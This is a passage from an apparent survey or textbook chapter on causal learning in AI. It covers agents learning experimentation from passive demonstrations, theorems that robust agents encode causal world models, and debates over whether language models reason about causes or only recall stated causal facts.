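The agents in the previous section learned from the results of their own actions. A network trained by behavioural cloning learns only from what an expert did, and a language model in its basic training learns only from what people have written. Such passive data do not in general reveal what causes what. In *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) asked whether a network could still learn from passive data how to run experiments, and then run its own to work out the causes in a new system. They compare this to learning to be a scientist from a textbook of past experiments.

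A passive learner did not choose the actions in its data, but the data is not necessarily observational, because someone else may have intervened to produce it. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the results of an experiment are still interventional data for someone who only reads about them.

### The argument

The argument has four steps:

1. An expert faces many systems with different causal graphs. In each one, it sets every variable in turn, watches what changes, and then uses the results to reach a goal.
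2. The experiments follow a routine that doesn't depend on the graph, so a network can learn to copy the routine and carry it out on a new system.
3. By doing so, the network collects the interventional data on the new system that its training data lacked.
4. The expert's later choices depend on its results in a regular way. If the network has learned this dependence, it can also choose well in the new system.

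The last step is the uncertain one. Lampinen and colleagues claim only that nothing in principle prevents it, and they test it by experiment.

The argument assumes that there are records of an expert experimenting, and that the network can intervene once it is in use. It also assumes that someone has listed the variables, and that there are few enough to set each one. Setting variables one at a time will miss any effect that two of them have only in combination, and ten variables already form 45 pairs to test.

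### Graphs of five and ten variables

The first test resembles the task that Dasgupta and colleagues used with reward-trained agents. Each episode has a new graph over five variables, A to E. The agent has five steps in which it can set a variable to 4 or −4, and it sees every variable before and after. The environment then names one variable, and the agent must choose the setting that raises it most. The expert sets each variable once, starting with a random one, and then makes the best choice. A transformer learned to predict the expert's actions without taking any itself.

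D never affected E, even indirectly, in any of the 1,277 graph structures used in training. In the test graphs, D was either the best variable to set to influence E or lay on the path from the best variable to E. The network had a separate input and output for each variable, so its design didn't carry over what it had learned about A and E to D and E. It could have learned from the demonstrations that setting D never affects E, yet it earned close to the highest possible reward in both kinds of test graph.

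Simple rules would also earn some reward, so Lampinen and colleagues compared the agent's choices with four baselines. One repeats the setting that gave the highest value of the named variable. Another uses the setting that changed this variable most, and reverses the setting's sign if the variable fell. The other two fit regressions to the values the agent saw and pick the variable with the steepest slope. One of these considers each variable alone, and the other controls for the rest.

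These rules can fail because the environment shrinks negative values to a fifth of their size. Suppose that B affects E with strength −1.5, C affects E with strength 0.5, there is no noise, and everything starts at 0:

| Setting | Value of E |
|---|---|
| B = 4 (tried) | −6, shrunk to −1.2 |
| C = 4 (tried) | 2 |
| B = −4 (not tried) | 6 |

The first two baselines both choose C = 4 and get 2. An agent that has learned how the shrinking works can infer that B = −4 would give 6. The trained agent's choices matched the expert's significantly more often than they matched any baseline's. Without the shrinking, the baselines agreed with the expert more often and the agent's advantage was smaller.

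This agent, like those of Dasgupta and colleagues, could probably handle most episodes without a graph, by remembering how each setting changed the named variable and correcting for the shrinking. But correlations remembered from training can't explain the result, because D had no effect on E in training.

Agents did much worse when they could only watch the undisturbed system, in both training and testing. This fits the claim in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape* that fine-tuning and examples in a prompt have a provably limited ability to separate graphs with similar observational data. The agent also generalised less well when it trained on only 428 graph structures, and poorly with 195. An agent trained on purely linear systems still earned over 75% of the best possible reward on systems with shrinking.

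The second test had ten variables, of which only five mattered in any episode. A cue marked those five, and the expert experimented only on them. The researchers kept some of the 252 possible sets of five out of training. On these new sets, the agent quickly learned to set each marked variable once and leave the others alone. Lampinen and colleagues call this adaptive experimentation, but the agent only had to follow the cue and did not have to decide from one result what to try next. They acknowledge that their graphs are small and have no loops, and that they built the agent's inputs and outputs to fit the number of variables.

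### What explanations add

Lampinen and colleagues then moved to small rooms that the agent sees as pixels. The objects in a room vary in colour, shape and texture. In each episode, the agent earns a reward for picking up the object that is unique in one of these features, but it can't see which feature counts. It has three trials with a wand that changes an object's features. If it gives one object a unique colour, picks that object up and earns nothing, colour isn't the feature that counts. In the final trial there is no wand, and each object is unique in a different feature.

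Agents that copied an expert learned this task and handled new combinations of features. They also coped when all three features needed a harder type of experiment, in which changing one object makes a different one unique, although at most two features had needed this in training. The agents were also trained to predict sentences explaining each result, for example that shape was the feature that counted and that the chosen object was the only square. Agents trained without these sentences learned and generalised much less well.

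Explanations mattered even more in a version without the wand. In training, the rewarded object was unique in colour, shape and texture, so any of the three could explain the reward, much as either the coin or the end of the level could explain the reward in CoinRun. In the test, one object had a unique colour, another a unique shape and a third a unique texture. Agents trained to predict explanations about shape chose the object with the unique shape, and those trained on explanations about texture or colour chose the object unique in that feature.

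Because the confounded experience was the same in each case, the explanations must have determined the choice. The agents got the causal information that the data lacked from the explanations, rather than discovering it themselves. An agent trained on false explanations would presumably learn the wrong feature just as easily. This matters for language models because ordinary text contains many explanations. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that these could provide the reference to the world outside the data that Pearl found missing in machine learning.

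### Examples in a prompt

Lampinen and colleagues tested this on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters trained only to predict text. They described the game in text and put four complete example games in the prompt. The feature that mattered was always one of the same two in the examples, and was the third in the test game. Chinchilla could generalise to the third feature when the examples included explanations and step-by-step reasoning, but not when they included neither. Either one alone helped, and the two together were more reliable.

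For each condition, the researchers compared ten candidate prompts on 20 games with the two familiar features and kept the best. The expert in the examples always tested colour, then shape, then texture, so the prompt did show an experiment on the third feature, although that experiment always failed. Chinchilla could copy the sequence of experiments, and it generalised only how to use the results.

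Another test supports this reading. Chinchilla did worse when the expert in the examples stopped experimenting as soon as it found the right feature. It did drastically worse if texture was the third feature, because the examples then never showed the expert testing texture.

Chinchilla is several generations old, but *Active Causal Discovery Benchmark* (Deb, Shah and Krishnan, 2026) found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 still recovered causal graphs less accurately than a simple algorithm when the models chose the interventions.

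### Why cloning failed in an earlier study

Kosoy, Chan and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses*, had reported that behavioural cloning did very badly on a similar task. Their environment simulates a "blicket detector", a machine from child psychology that lights up when certain objects, called blickets, are placed on it. In some episodes one blicket is enough to light it, and in others it takes two. The agent can try any combination of three objects for as long as it chooses before starting a quiz about which are blickets. Each right answer earns 1 point and each wrong answer loses 1, so guessing averages 0 and the best score is 3.

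The study compared plain cloning with a decision transformer, which learns from records that include the rewards and is then prompted for actions that lead to a score of 3.

| Source of the training records | Plain cloning | Decision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 0.22 | 0.16 |
| Random actions, with 15 forced steps of exploration | 0.04 | 2.37 |
| Reward-trained agent (the one whose records gave the best result) | 0.12 | 0.74 |

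Three differences from the study by Lampinen and colleagues probably explain the contrast. First, nobody in these records was a skilled experimenter. An agent acting at random had a 97% chance of starting the quiz within five steps, and the reward-trained agents also tended to start it too soon. By contrast, the four- and five-year-olds in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models* (Kosoy, Liu and colleagues, 2022) lit the machine within half a minute on average, then kept experimenting for two or three minutes.

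The networks also differed in memory. The cloned network was simple and responded only to its current observation, so it couldn't combine the results of several tests. Lampinen and colleagues used a transformer with memory of the whole episode.

Finally, cloning copies the demonstrator's answers as well as its experiments. If a random demonstrator guesses in the quiz, a perfect copy will also score about 0. The decision transformer could do better because it had the rewards, which separate good answers from bad ones. Its score of 2.37 shows that a passive learner can learn this task even from random experiments, given enough of them and a record of which answers were right. No experiment varied these three differences one at a time, so it isn't clear how much each contributed.

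### When the expert knows too much

A skilled demonstrator can be a poor teacher of experimentation if it has information the learner lacks. *A Bayesian Solution To The Imitation Gap* (2024) points out that an expert who can already see the answer has no reason to explore, so its demonstrations contain no exploration to copy. *IGDrivSim* (2024) tested this with an expert that always saw the position of a goal and a learner that saw it only when close to it, and the learner never learned to search. When both had the same view, whether full or partial, the learner quickly reached the best possible score by cloning the expert.

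*Shaking the foundations* (2021) describes a related failure. Suppose an expert knows which of two doors is safe and always opens that one. A network trained on records of these choices will learn that the opened door is the safe one. When it then opens a door itself, it will treat its own choice as evidence that the door is safe. The paper calls this a delusion and shows that it arises only when a hidden confounder affects both the actions and the observations in the records.

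The expert in the five-variable graphs avoids both problems. It picks its first variable and the sign of each setting at random, so its experiments carry no private information about the graph, and it bases its final choice on their results. Much human behaviour is different because people usually act on knowledge that is missing from the record of their actions.

### Later tests

The expert in *EVOLvE* (Nie, Su and colleagues, 2024) also has no private information. The tasks are bandits, and the expert is an algorithm called UCB (upper confidence bound). At each step t, UCB picks the option with the highest sum of its average reward so far and a bonus of α√(ln t / N). Here N is the number of times UCB has tried that option, and α is a constant. With α = 1, after 100 choices the bonus is 1.07 for an option tried 4 times and 0.30 for one tried 50 times, so UCB keeps returning to options it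 has rarely tried.

Two Google language models received records of UCB's choices, either as five examples in the prompt or as fine-tuning data. The table shows how often each earned significantly more than the other models and methods compared.

| | Gemini 1.5 Flash (smaller) | Gemini 1.5 Pro (larger) |
|---|---|---|
| List of its own past choices and rewards | 27.7% | 45.5% |
| Summary of its own past choices and rewards | 34.8% | 60.0% |
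| UCB examples in the prompt (best version) | 50.2% | 56.4% |
| Fine-tuned on UCB records (best version) | 65.6% | not tested |

UCB itself scored 90.6%. The examples helped the smaller model but slightly hurt the larger one, and Nie and colleagues suspect they disrupted the larger model's step-by-step reasoning. Fine-tuning on easy problems with 5 options also raised the smaller model's score on hard problems with 20 options from 34.0% to 48.4%. This is good evidence that a language model can learn a general exploration strategy from records. But the options in a bandit don't affect one another, so the test doesn't show whether the model can work out a causal graph.

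*Behavioral Exploration* (Wagenmaker, Zhou and Levine, 2025) trained robot controllers on demonstrations of ordinary tasks that contained no deliberate exploration. Suppose experts go to one goal 95% of the time and to another 5% of the time. A controller that copied these experts would need 20 attempts on average to reach the second goal. The paper instead trained a network to predict the expert's action from two additional inputs, a history of states already visited and a measure of how much new ground the expert's next movements would add. In use, this measure is set high, so the network favours actions that an expert might take but that it has not yet tried.

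In simulated scenes where the robot had to discover which of several tasks earned success, this method needed a third to a half as many attempts as plain cloning. On a real robot arm that had to touch each of two objects within five attempts, it succeeded about 40% more often. Adding the history alone could make plain cloning much worse, as de Haan and colleagues had found. The method teaches a robot to try different things, which is useful for experimenting, but not to infer causes from the results.

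Lampinen and colleagues expect agents that also learn by acting to develop more robust strategies than agents that only watch. People also seem to benefit from acting. In *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), adults who chose their own tests did well on rules that require two causes together, which adults in earlier studies had struggled to learn from evidence chosen for them.

Recent systems often combine imitation with training by reward. *From Views to Worlds* (2026) first trains a model to copy a larger model's successful explorations of 3D scenes and then improves it by reward. In *Don't Mask the Environment*, Zhang, Makhija and colleagues (2026) found that what a model learns to predict in the first stage affects how it explores in the second. The usual method trains the model to predict only the actions in the records. When they also trained an 8-billion-parameter model to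 predict what the environment returned after each action, the share of tasks it later solved at least once in 16 attempts was 3.4 percentage points higher, but it was somewhat less reliable on a single attempt.

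## Must an agent that copes with change have learned a causal model?

The agents in the last two sections did well on small families of tasks, and some could have done so without a causal graph. Richens and Everitt instead asked what an agent must have learned if it does well under every change of a certain kind. They proved that an observer could reconstruct the causal model of such an agent's environment from the agent's choices alone.

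### Working out a probability from a choice

Suppose X is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. An agent that can't see X guesses its value and earns 1 if the guess is right. Now someone changes the environment by forcing X to 0 with probability q, and tells the agent what q is. X is then 1 with probability 0.8 × (1 − q). Guessing 1 is best when this is above 0.5, which means q is below 0.375.

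An observer who doesn't know that P(X=1) is 0.8 can work it out by varying q and watching when the agent changes its guess. The agent switches at q = 0.375, where the two guesses are equally good, so P(X=1) × (1 − 0.375) = 0.5 and P(X=1) must be 0.8. The observer needs to know the rule for the reward but doesn't need to see X.

The same trick reveals causal arrows. Take the chain X → Z → Y from the first section, in which Z matches X in 80% of cases and Y matches Z in 80%, and let the agent guess Y. The observer can work out the chain in three steps:

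1. Set Z to 1, with X set to 1 and then to 0, and each time force Y to 0 with probability q. The agent switches from guessing 1 to guessing 0 at q = 0.375 in both cases. So Y is 1 with probability 0.8 when Z is 1, whatever X is. Setting Z to 0 and forcing Y to 1 gives a probability of 0.2 in the same way.
2. Set X to 1 and leave Z alone. The agent now switches at about q = 0.265, so P(Y=1 given do(X=1)) = 0.5/(1 − 0.265) = 0.68.
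3. X affects Y only through Z, so the probability a that Z is 1 after do(X=1) must satisfy 0.8a + 0.2(1 − a) = 0.68. This gives a = 0.8.

The observer has learned how X affects Z from the agent's guesses about Y. The graph X ← Z → Y fits the same records, but if it were the true graph, step 2 would give 0.5, and the agent would guess 0 as soon as q rose above zero.

The general proof also works backward from the reward to its causes. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* gives the intuition that an agent that can control its reward despite disturbances must have learned how the reward depends on its direct causes, how those depend on their own causes, and so on.

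### The theorems

The theorems concern local interventions, which change a variable by a rule that depends only on that variable's own value. Examples are fixing the value, adding a constant to it, and swapping 0 and 1. Richens and Everitt chose these because describing them doesn't require knowing the causal graph. A mixture carries out one of several local interventions, each with a given probability, as in the guessing example.

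Regret is how much worse a policy does than the best possible policy. Let σ be a mixture, π_σ the agent's policy under σ, and U its reward. The agent's regret is at most δ if, for every σ:

E[U under π_σ] ≥ E[U under the best policy for σ] − δ

For almost all environments that meet two conditions, these policies determine an approximate causal model of every variable that affects the reward. Each probability P′ in this model is close to the true probability P:

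|P′(v given its direct causes) − P(v given its direct causes)| ≤ γ(δ)

Here γ(0) = 0, so the reconstruction is exact when there is no regret, and γ grows linearly with δ for small δ. With some regret, the recovered graph may lack arrows for weak effects, but it contains no false ones.

"Almost all" excludes exact coincidences, such as when a variable changes how much the reward varies but never its average. The first condition is that no single policy is best in every environment, since otherwise the agent wouldn't need to adapt. The second, discussed below, is that the agent's decision doesn't affect its environment.

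In the guessing example, regret makes the observer's estimate less precise. Guessing 1 earns on average 0.6 − 1.6q more than guessing 0. An agent with a regret of up to 0.08 can therefore switch anywhere between q = 0.325 and q = 0.425, which puts the observer's estimate of P(X=1) between 0.74 and 0.87. Halving the regret narrows this range to 0.77 to 0.83. An agent with a regret of up to 0.6 could always guess 0 and never switch.

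The converse theorem is that a causal model that includes all common causes is enough to work out the best policy for any reward that depends on the model's variables, and for a broader class of changes than local interventions. If the model's probabilities are off by at most a small ε, the regret grows linearly with ε. Together, the theorems imply that policies that do well on a single reward under enough changes contain the information needed to find good policies for other rewards in the same environment.

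Richens and Everitt tested the reconstruction method on 1,000 randomly generated environments. In each, one of two hidden variables caused the other, and a simulated agent chose between two options. The researchers used the true model to calculate the better option. The agent chose at random if the worse option was within the regret bound, and otherwise took the better one. When this bound was 30% of the difference in expected reward between the two options before any change, the method found the correct graph in about 90% of environments, compared with 50% for guessing. This shows that the method tolerates imperfect agents, but it isn't evidence that training produces agents with such low regret, because these agents weren't trained.

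The theorems also limit what training can achieve. We can't tell from observational data which variable is the cause in the Gaussian pair from the section on hidden causes, so no method that learns only from such data can guarantee good predictions of Y after someone sets X. Richens and Everitt say that adapting to new conditions has a causal discovery problem hidden within it.

### What the proof assumes

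The proof assumes that the agent's decision does not affect the other variables that determine its reward. Guessing, classifying and forecasting usually satisfy this condition, but steering a car does not. Under this assumption, the agent cannot influence any variable in the causal model, so the original theorem concerns how well the agent copes with changes that others make, not whether it knows the effects of its own actions.

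Richens and Everitt adopted this condition to simplify the proof and expected the result to hold without it. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, proved a version for agents whose actions do affect their environment, such as a robot that uses tools in an industrial plant.

The agent must also know which change has occurred. Richens and Everitt argue that this makes the theorem stronger, because coping with an unknown change is at least as hard and so requires at least as much knowledge. Their argument is sound, but it may apply to very few agents. In the guessing example, an agent that isn't told q and sees nothing can't switch at the right point. Its regret can reach 0.6 if it always guesses 0, and 1 if it always guesses 1.

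An agent could instead learn by trial and error after each change. A simple bandit learner that tries both guesses many times at each value of q will end up guessing 1 below 0.375 and 0 above it. The rewards in each new environment supply the information, so an observer could work out the 0.8 from the learner's final choices even though the learner has no representation of X or of anyone forcing X.

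Richens and Everitt claim only that agents that adapt without retraining must have learned a causal model. Their reconstruction method also applies to agents that retrain. In one of their examples, a doctor finds a new policy for prescribing pain relief by trial and error after a treatment has removed a hidden disease. Good choices after a period of practice are therefore much weaker evidence of a causal model than good choices on the first attempt.

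In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) study an agent that isn't told what has changed and must infer it from its own history. Suppose a robot works in one of two buildings with identical junctions, and the charger is to the left of the junction in one and to the right in the other. If the robot does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory at the junction must differ between them.

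They prove a lower bound on this difference, which ranges from 0 (the memories have the same distribution) to 1 (they never overlap). If the robot always reaches the junction, a wrong turn reduces its reward by 0.9 after discounting for delay, and its reward is within 0.09 of the best possible, then the difference is at least 1 − 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.8.

This is a much weaker conclusion than that the robot has a causal model, because the robot needs to remember only which building it is in. Yamin and colleagues show that one can decode the approximate effects of actions from the memory, but only if the memory also contains enough information to estimate how well each action would serve a set of further goals that test one-step predictions.

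The most demanding assumption is that the agent has low regret under every mixture of local interventions on every variable that affects its reward, including variables it can't see. A variable with two values has four local interventions (leave it alone, set it to 0, set it to 1, or swap the values). Ten such variables have 4¹⁰ combinations, more than a million, and these can be mixed in infinitely many proportions.

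An observer learns less from an agent that handles fewer changes. If the observer in the guessing example can rely on the agent only at q = 0, 0.3 and 0.5, they can tell only that the switch lies between 0.3 and 0.5, and so that P(X=1) is between 0.71 and 1. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes still have some causal knowledge, but their theorems don't specify how much.

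### New goals instead of new environments

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves a related theorem in which the goal varies and the environment stays fixed. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can always see which one it is in. From each state, an action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A world model here is an estimate of these probabilities.

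Their proof also relies on a switching point. Suppose that taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with probability 0.8. The observer asks the agent to take action a in state s ten times and achieve either of two goals. The first goal is for s′ to follow at most r times, and the second is for it to follow more than r times. The agent's first move commits it to one of them. The first goal has a probability of 0.32 when r is 7 and 0.62 when r is 8, so the best agent switches to it at r = 8. The observer then estimates the probability of reaching s′ as 8/10.

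The theorem allows for imperfect agents. Let n be the largest number of sub-goals in any goal the agent can handle, and suppose the agent's chance of success is always at least 1 − δ times the best possible. The error in the estimate P̂ then satisfies:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

For P = 0.8 and n = 101, the bound is 0.06 if δ is 0.1, and only 0.08 if δ is 0.5. Success at long tasks therefore requires an accurate model, even if the agent often fails. Richens and colleagues prove that this doesn't hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes. Such an agent only needs to know which action is best, so it can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

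They also tested the method on an agent trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal length, the agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem gave no guarantee, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agent learned to handle longer goals.

A world model of this kind contains less causal information than a causal model. Suppose each state consists of two variables, X and Y, and X affects Y within the same time step. The probabilities of moving between states would generally be the same if Y affected X instead. An agent can use these probabilities to plan for any goal, but it can't work out from them what would happen if someone else forced X to a new value. Richens and colleagues conclude that coping with new environments requires strictly more knowledge than coping with new goals. The bandit learner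 in the first section had the same limitation, since it knew only the effects of its own levers.

### Random choices and hidden states

This theorem assumes that the agent never acts at random and can see the whole state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. For agents that choose partly at random, the proof requires δ to be below 0.5, because an agent that tosses a coin between two opposite goals achieves at least half the best possible chance of success without revealing anything about the environment.

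The result for hidden states is stranger because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. This raises the question of how an agent that never knows where it is could have a model of the world. Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof have no time limit, so wandering at random is as good as any other way of pursuing them. The agent only has to decide, on its first move, which goal it is more likely to reach. The goals refer to the true states, so the agent can reach one without knowing that it has.

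If the goals referred only to what the agent can see, it might not need to know the true probabilities. Cifuentes adds that rewarding speed might also make the result false.

He also shows that far fewer goals are enough if each offers a choice between two simple alternatives. In the example with P = 0.8, the agent could choose between seeing s′ follow r times in a row and seeing some other state follow once, which has probability 0.2. The best agent prefers the run of s′ up to r = 7, since 0.8⁷ is about 0.21, and the other state from r = 8, since 0.8⁸ is about 0.17. That one switch shows that P is between about 0.797 and 0.812.

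These examples make the theorem look less surprising. An agent that always picks the more likely side in a long series of bets about a probability must, in some sense, know that probability. The theorem's assumption about the agent's performance therefore already contains most of its conclusion.

### Does the agent have the model, or only the observer?

The main objection to reading these theorems as results about understanding is that a model one can extract from an agent's behaviour need not exist inside the agent. A table could list the best guess in the first example for q = 0, 0.001, 0.002 and so on up to 1. Anyone could use it to work out that P(X=1) is about 0.8, but no entry is a probability, and looking up a guess involves no reasoning about causes. Richens and colleagues accept this limit. They write that their theorem proves that the agent's policy encodes a world model, but not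 that the agent uses that model to plan, and that the theorem doesn't support deeper claims about what the agent knows.

The theorems are still informative despite this objection, because the extraction procedure receives only the agent's policy and is the same for every agent and environment they cover. The information about the environment must therefore come from the agent. Probes are harder to interpret in this respect because they learn from correct answers and may supply part of the model themselves.

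The theorems are also stronger than the good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often cite for the same claim. That theorem is usually taken to mean that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens and Everitt point out that it technically shows only that some optimal controller is a deterministic function of the system's state, a condition that a controller doing the same thing in every state would meet.

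Compactness is another reason to expect a causal model, although this argument isn't part of the proofs. A chain of ten variables with two values each has only 19 probabilities but allows more than a million combinations of local interventions. A network that chose well under all of them would need a huge table unless it calculated its choices from something more compact, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. For a small number of changes, a table or a set of rules of thumb would work just as well.

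We can also underestimate what an agent has learned if we judge it only by its behaviour. An agent that has an accurate model but plans badly will have high regret, and the extraction may then fail. Looking inside the network can help in such cases. Editing its internal activity, as Li and colleagues did with the Othello network, also tests whether the network uses a representation, which the theorems do not establish.

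### How close real agents come

The experiments in these papers used toy settings. Nobody has shown that an agent outside such settings has low regret under anything close to the full set of interventions. Its environment would also rarely satisfy the other assumptions. A factory or a website, for example, has a vast number of states, most of them hidden, and its rules change over time.

The trained agents in earlier sections often failed after a single change. The CoinRun agents, for example, ignored the coin when the researchers moved it, a change that separates a proxy from the goal. The theorems apply only to agents that succeed, so they don't show that an agent that fails has no causal knowledge. But the converse theorem implies that a correct causal model contains enough information to find the coin, so an agent that fails must either lack such a model or not use it.

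Dasgupta and colleagues' agents came closer to meeting the theorem's conditions, since they knew which variable the environment had set and their answers had no effect on the other variables. But each graph had only four such changes, few enough for the sign-reversing trick to work. The trick would not have been enough with more values and mixtures, which is why the theorem requires such a large set of changes.

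Agents that pursue long goals in a fixed environment, such as warehouse robots, come closer to meeting the second theorem's conditions. But even an agent that met them might know little about rare events. Suppose an agent handles goals with up to 50 sub-goals at least half as well as the best possible agent, and one of its actions causes an accident 1% of the time. The bound on the error is then about 2.8 percentage points, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agent can tell this risk from zero.

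## Do language models reason about causes or recall stated causal facts?

The theorems in the last section work because an agent needs information about its environment to choose well under enough changes. A correct answer to a question is weaker evidence, because a language model may only be repeating a statement from its training text.

*Causal Parrots* (Zečević, Willig and colleagues, 2023) argues that when language models answer causal questions correctly, they are recalling causal facts stated in their training text. Pearl's dismissal of large models as "castles in the air" partly prompted the paper. If the models had no foundations, their occasional correct answers to causal questions needed another explanation.

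### Causal facts as data

Someone can learn that altitude affects temperature by measuring both in many places and assuming, for example, that the effect is linear and the noise isn't Gaussian. They can also read it in an encyclopedia, without working it out themselves. Zečević and colleagues see this second way of learning as a loophole in Bareinboim and colleagues' theorem about observational data, because the data can themselves contain statements about causes.

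"Causal Parrots" calls one structural causal model (SCM) "meta" with respect to another if observing the first is enough on its own to answer questions about interventions in the second. The variables of a meta-SCM can therefore be causal facts about another model.

Their example starts from a real correlation of 0.79 between a country's chocolate consumption and its number of Nobel laureates per head, for which national wealth is a likely common cause. In a simplified version, each country flips three fair coins, for wealth, chocolate and science. Consumption is high exactly when the wealth and chocolate coins both land heads, and laureates are numerous exactly when the wealth and science coins both do. If a country's consumption is high, its wealth coin must have landed heads, so the probability that it has many laureates is 1/2. Across all countries that probability is 1/4, and making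 a country eat more chocolate would not change it.

The meta-SCM has a single variable, W, whose value is the causal graph of the first model: chocolate ← wealth → laureates. Anyone who observes W can see that no arrow runs from chocolate to laureates, and can conclude, without intervening on anything, that an intervention on chocolate would leave the laureates at their usual rate. They still need ordinary records to learn that this rate is 1/4. An encyclopedia article that explains the correlation gives its reader the same information as W.

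### What the parrot paper argues and what it tests

The example proves that meta-SCMs exist, but it is a conjecture that language models depend on them. The conjecture is that a model answers a causal question correctly only because the fact was in its training data and giving that answer minimises the training loss. According to Zečević and colleagues, a proof would have to identify the meta-SCM behind the training text, show that answering with the stated facts minimises the training loss, and show that models give those answers. They considered the first two steps close to impossible and tested only the third. This test can't settle the question, because anyone who thinks that models reason also expects them to answer correctly.

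The paper also argues that language models can't be causal, since they learn from text and not from measurements, contain no explicit causal assumptions, and are subject to the theorem about observational data. The last reason conflicts with the loophole, because the theorem doesn't limit what a model can learn from text if text can state causal assumptions.

*LLM Cannot Discover Causality, and Should Be Restricted to Non-Decisional Support* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) makes another argument in principle. A language model predicts each word from all the words before it, while in a causal model each variable depends only on its direct causes. The paper concludes that language models should never decide whether a causal link exists or which way it runs. But the order in which a model produces words doesn't limit what it computes in between. The Othello network also predicted each move from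 all the earlier moves, and it still represented the board. The argument shows that predicting words doesn't require a causal model, but it doesn't rule out that one forms.

The experiments in "Causal Parrots" covered GPT-3, Luminous and OPT, and later GPT-4. Some questions took the form "If A causes B and B causes C, does A cause C?", with up to ten variables. Others replaced the letters with words, including the invented words Quab, Blaong and Wahrg.

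| Share correct | GPT-3 | Luminous | OPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chains of letters (20 questions) | 45% | 50% | 20% | 100% |
| Chains of real and invented words (15 questions) | 33% | 47% | 27% | 87% |

GPT-4 answered all six questions about invented words correctly. Zečević and colleagues suspect that an earlier version of their letter questions was in its training data, but they couldn't check. The correct answers about invented words are still a problem for a strict reading of the conjecture, because the relevant causal facts were only in the prompt. GPT-4 could have learned the pattern "if A causes B and B causes C, then A causes C" from text and applied it to the new words, which is a very simple inference but not the recall of a causal fact.

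The models did worse at reproducing published causal graphs when asked about each pair of variables separately. GPT-4's F1 scores on five small graphs ranged from 0.51 to 0.64. GPT-3 sometimes gave a very different graph when only the wording of the question changed. Zečević and colleagues conclude that language models may be parrots, but weak ones, because they often fail to repeat what they have presumably read.

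### The case for the models

Kıcıman, Ness and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Reasoning and Large Language Models*, gave a much more favourable assessment. One of their tests used the Tübingen collection of 108 cause-effect pairs, such as altitude and temperature, from which Lopez-Paz and colleagues had drawn their 82. The language models received only the names of the variables, whereas the random forest of Lopez-Paz and colleagues had received only the numbers. The best method chose the right direction for 97% of the pairs, 13 points above the best earlier algorithm. On CRASS, a multiple-choice test about what would have happened otherwise, the best score was 92%, a gain of 20 points. *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* objects that CRASS questions usually give a single premise and ask what would have followed without it, so they barely test reasoning about several interacting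 events.

Kıcıman and colleagues also checked whether the models had memorised the Tübingen collection. They gave each model the first columns of the collection's table and asked it to fill in the rest. According to *Emerging Synergies in Causality and Deep Generative Models* (2023), GPT-3.5 recalled 58% of the remaining cells and 19% of whole rows, and GPT-4 recalled 61% and 25%. The collection was probably in the training data, then, but the models gave the correct causal direction for many more pairs than they could recall in full.

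This gap doesn't rule out recall of causal facts, which is what the parrot conjecture is about. The check can detect memorised benchmark answers, but a model that can't recite the row for altitude and temperature may still have read elsewhere that it gets colder higher up. *DMCD* (2026), which combines a language model with statistical tests, has the same limitation. Its model couldn't complete sentences from the papers behind the benchmarks or identify those papers from descriptions of the variables, and the paper found no evidence that memorised graphs explained its results. But it notes that variable names alone can carry strong clues.

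Zečević and colleagues reply that the Tübingen results fit their conjecture and that some of the collection's answers are educated guesses. One pair, for example, consists of the week in which someone measured a cow's milk and the milk's protein content. They also report that Kıcıman and colleagues had accepted an early version of the conjecture as a reasonable explanation of their own results.

### Facts newer than the training data

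One way to rule out recall is to ask a model about things published after its training data end. Srivastava, Nagalapatti and colleagues (2025) did this with whole causal graphs in *Realizing LLMs' Causal Potential Requires Science-Grounded, Novel Benchmarks*. Amit Sharma, one of Kıcıman's co-authors, also co-wrote this paper.

They first tested how well models such as GPT-4 know the older graphs. Given only a graph's name and its variables, a model had to supply the arrows. GPT-4 scored a perfect F1 of 1.00 on three small textbook graphs (Asia, Cancer and Earthquake), between 0.36 and 0.49 on three larger ones, and 0 on four graphs from recent studies. In the parrot paper, where the questions didn't name the graph, GPT-4 scored only 0.51 on Cancer. A model can apparently store a whole graph and still fail to reproduce it when the questions take another form.

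A method that builds the graph by asking a language model a series of questions scored 0.93 on Asia and 0.54 on one of the new graphs, which has 11 variables related to Alzheimer's disease. When Srivastava and colleagues gave the model's graph to the PC algorithm as a starting point, the combination scored 0.67 on the Alzheimer's graph, better than either alone.

The drop from 0.93 to 0.54 is strong evidence that the old benchmarks overstated the models' ability. The new graph is also harder because the five experts who drew it up disagreed substantially and the final version kept any arrow that two of them supported, so the drop doesn't measure the effect of newness alone. A model scored 0 when it had to recall the same graph, so the 0.54 didn't come from a stored copy, though it could have come from separate facts about ageing and the brain.

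Chi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models*, distinguish level-1 reasoning, which retrieves causal knowledge from a model's weights or its prompt, from level-2 reasoning, which deduces new causal knowledge. Their benchmark, CausalProbe 2024, asks for the cause or effect of an event in news articles published after 1 January 2024. They tested four models whose training data ended earlier, between September 2021 and August 2023.

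All four models did significantly worse on the new questions than on three earlier benchmarks. On the hard version, Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% and Llama 2 7B answered about half the questions correctly. Chi and colleagues attribute the drop to the newness of the events and conclude that language models can do only level-1 reasoning.

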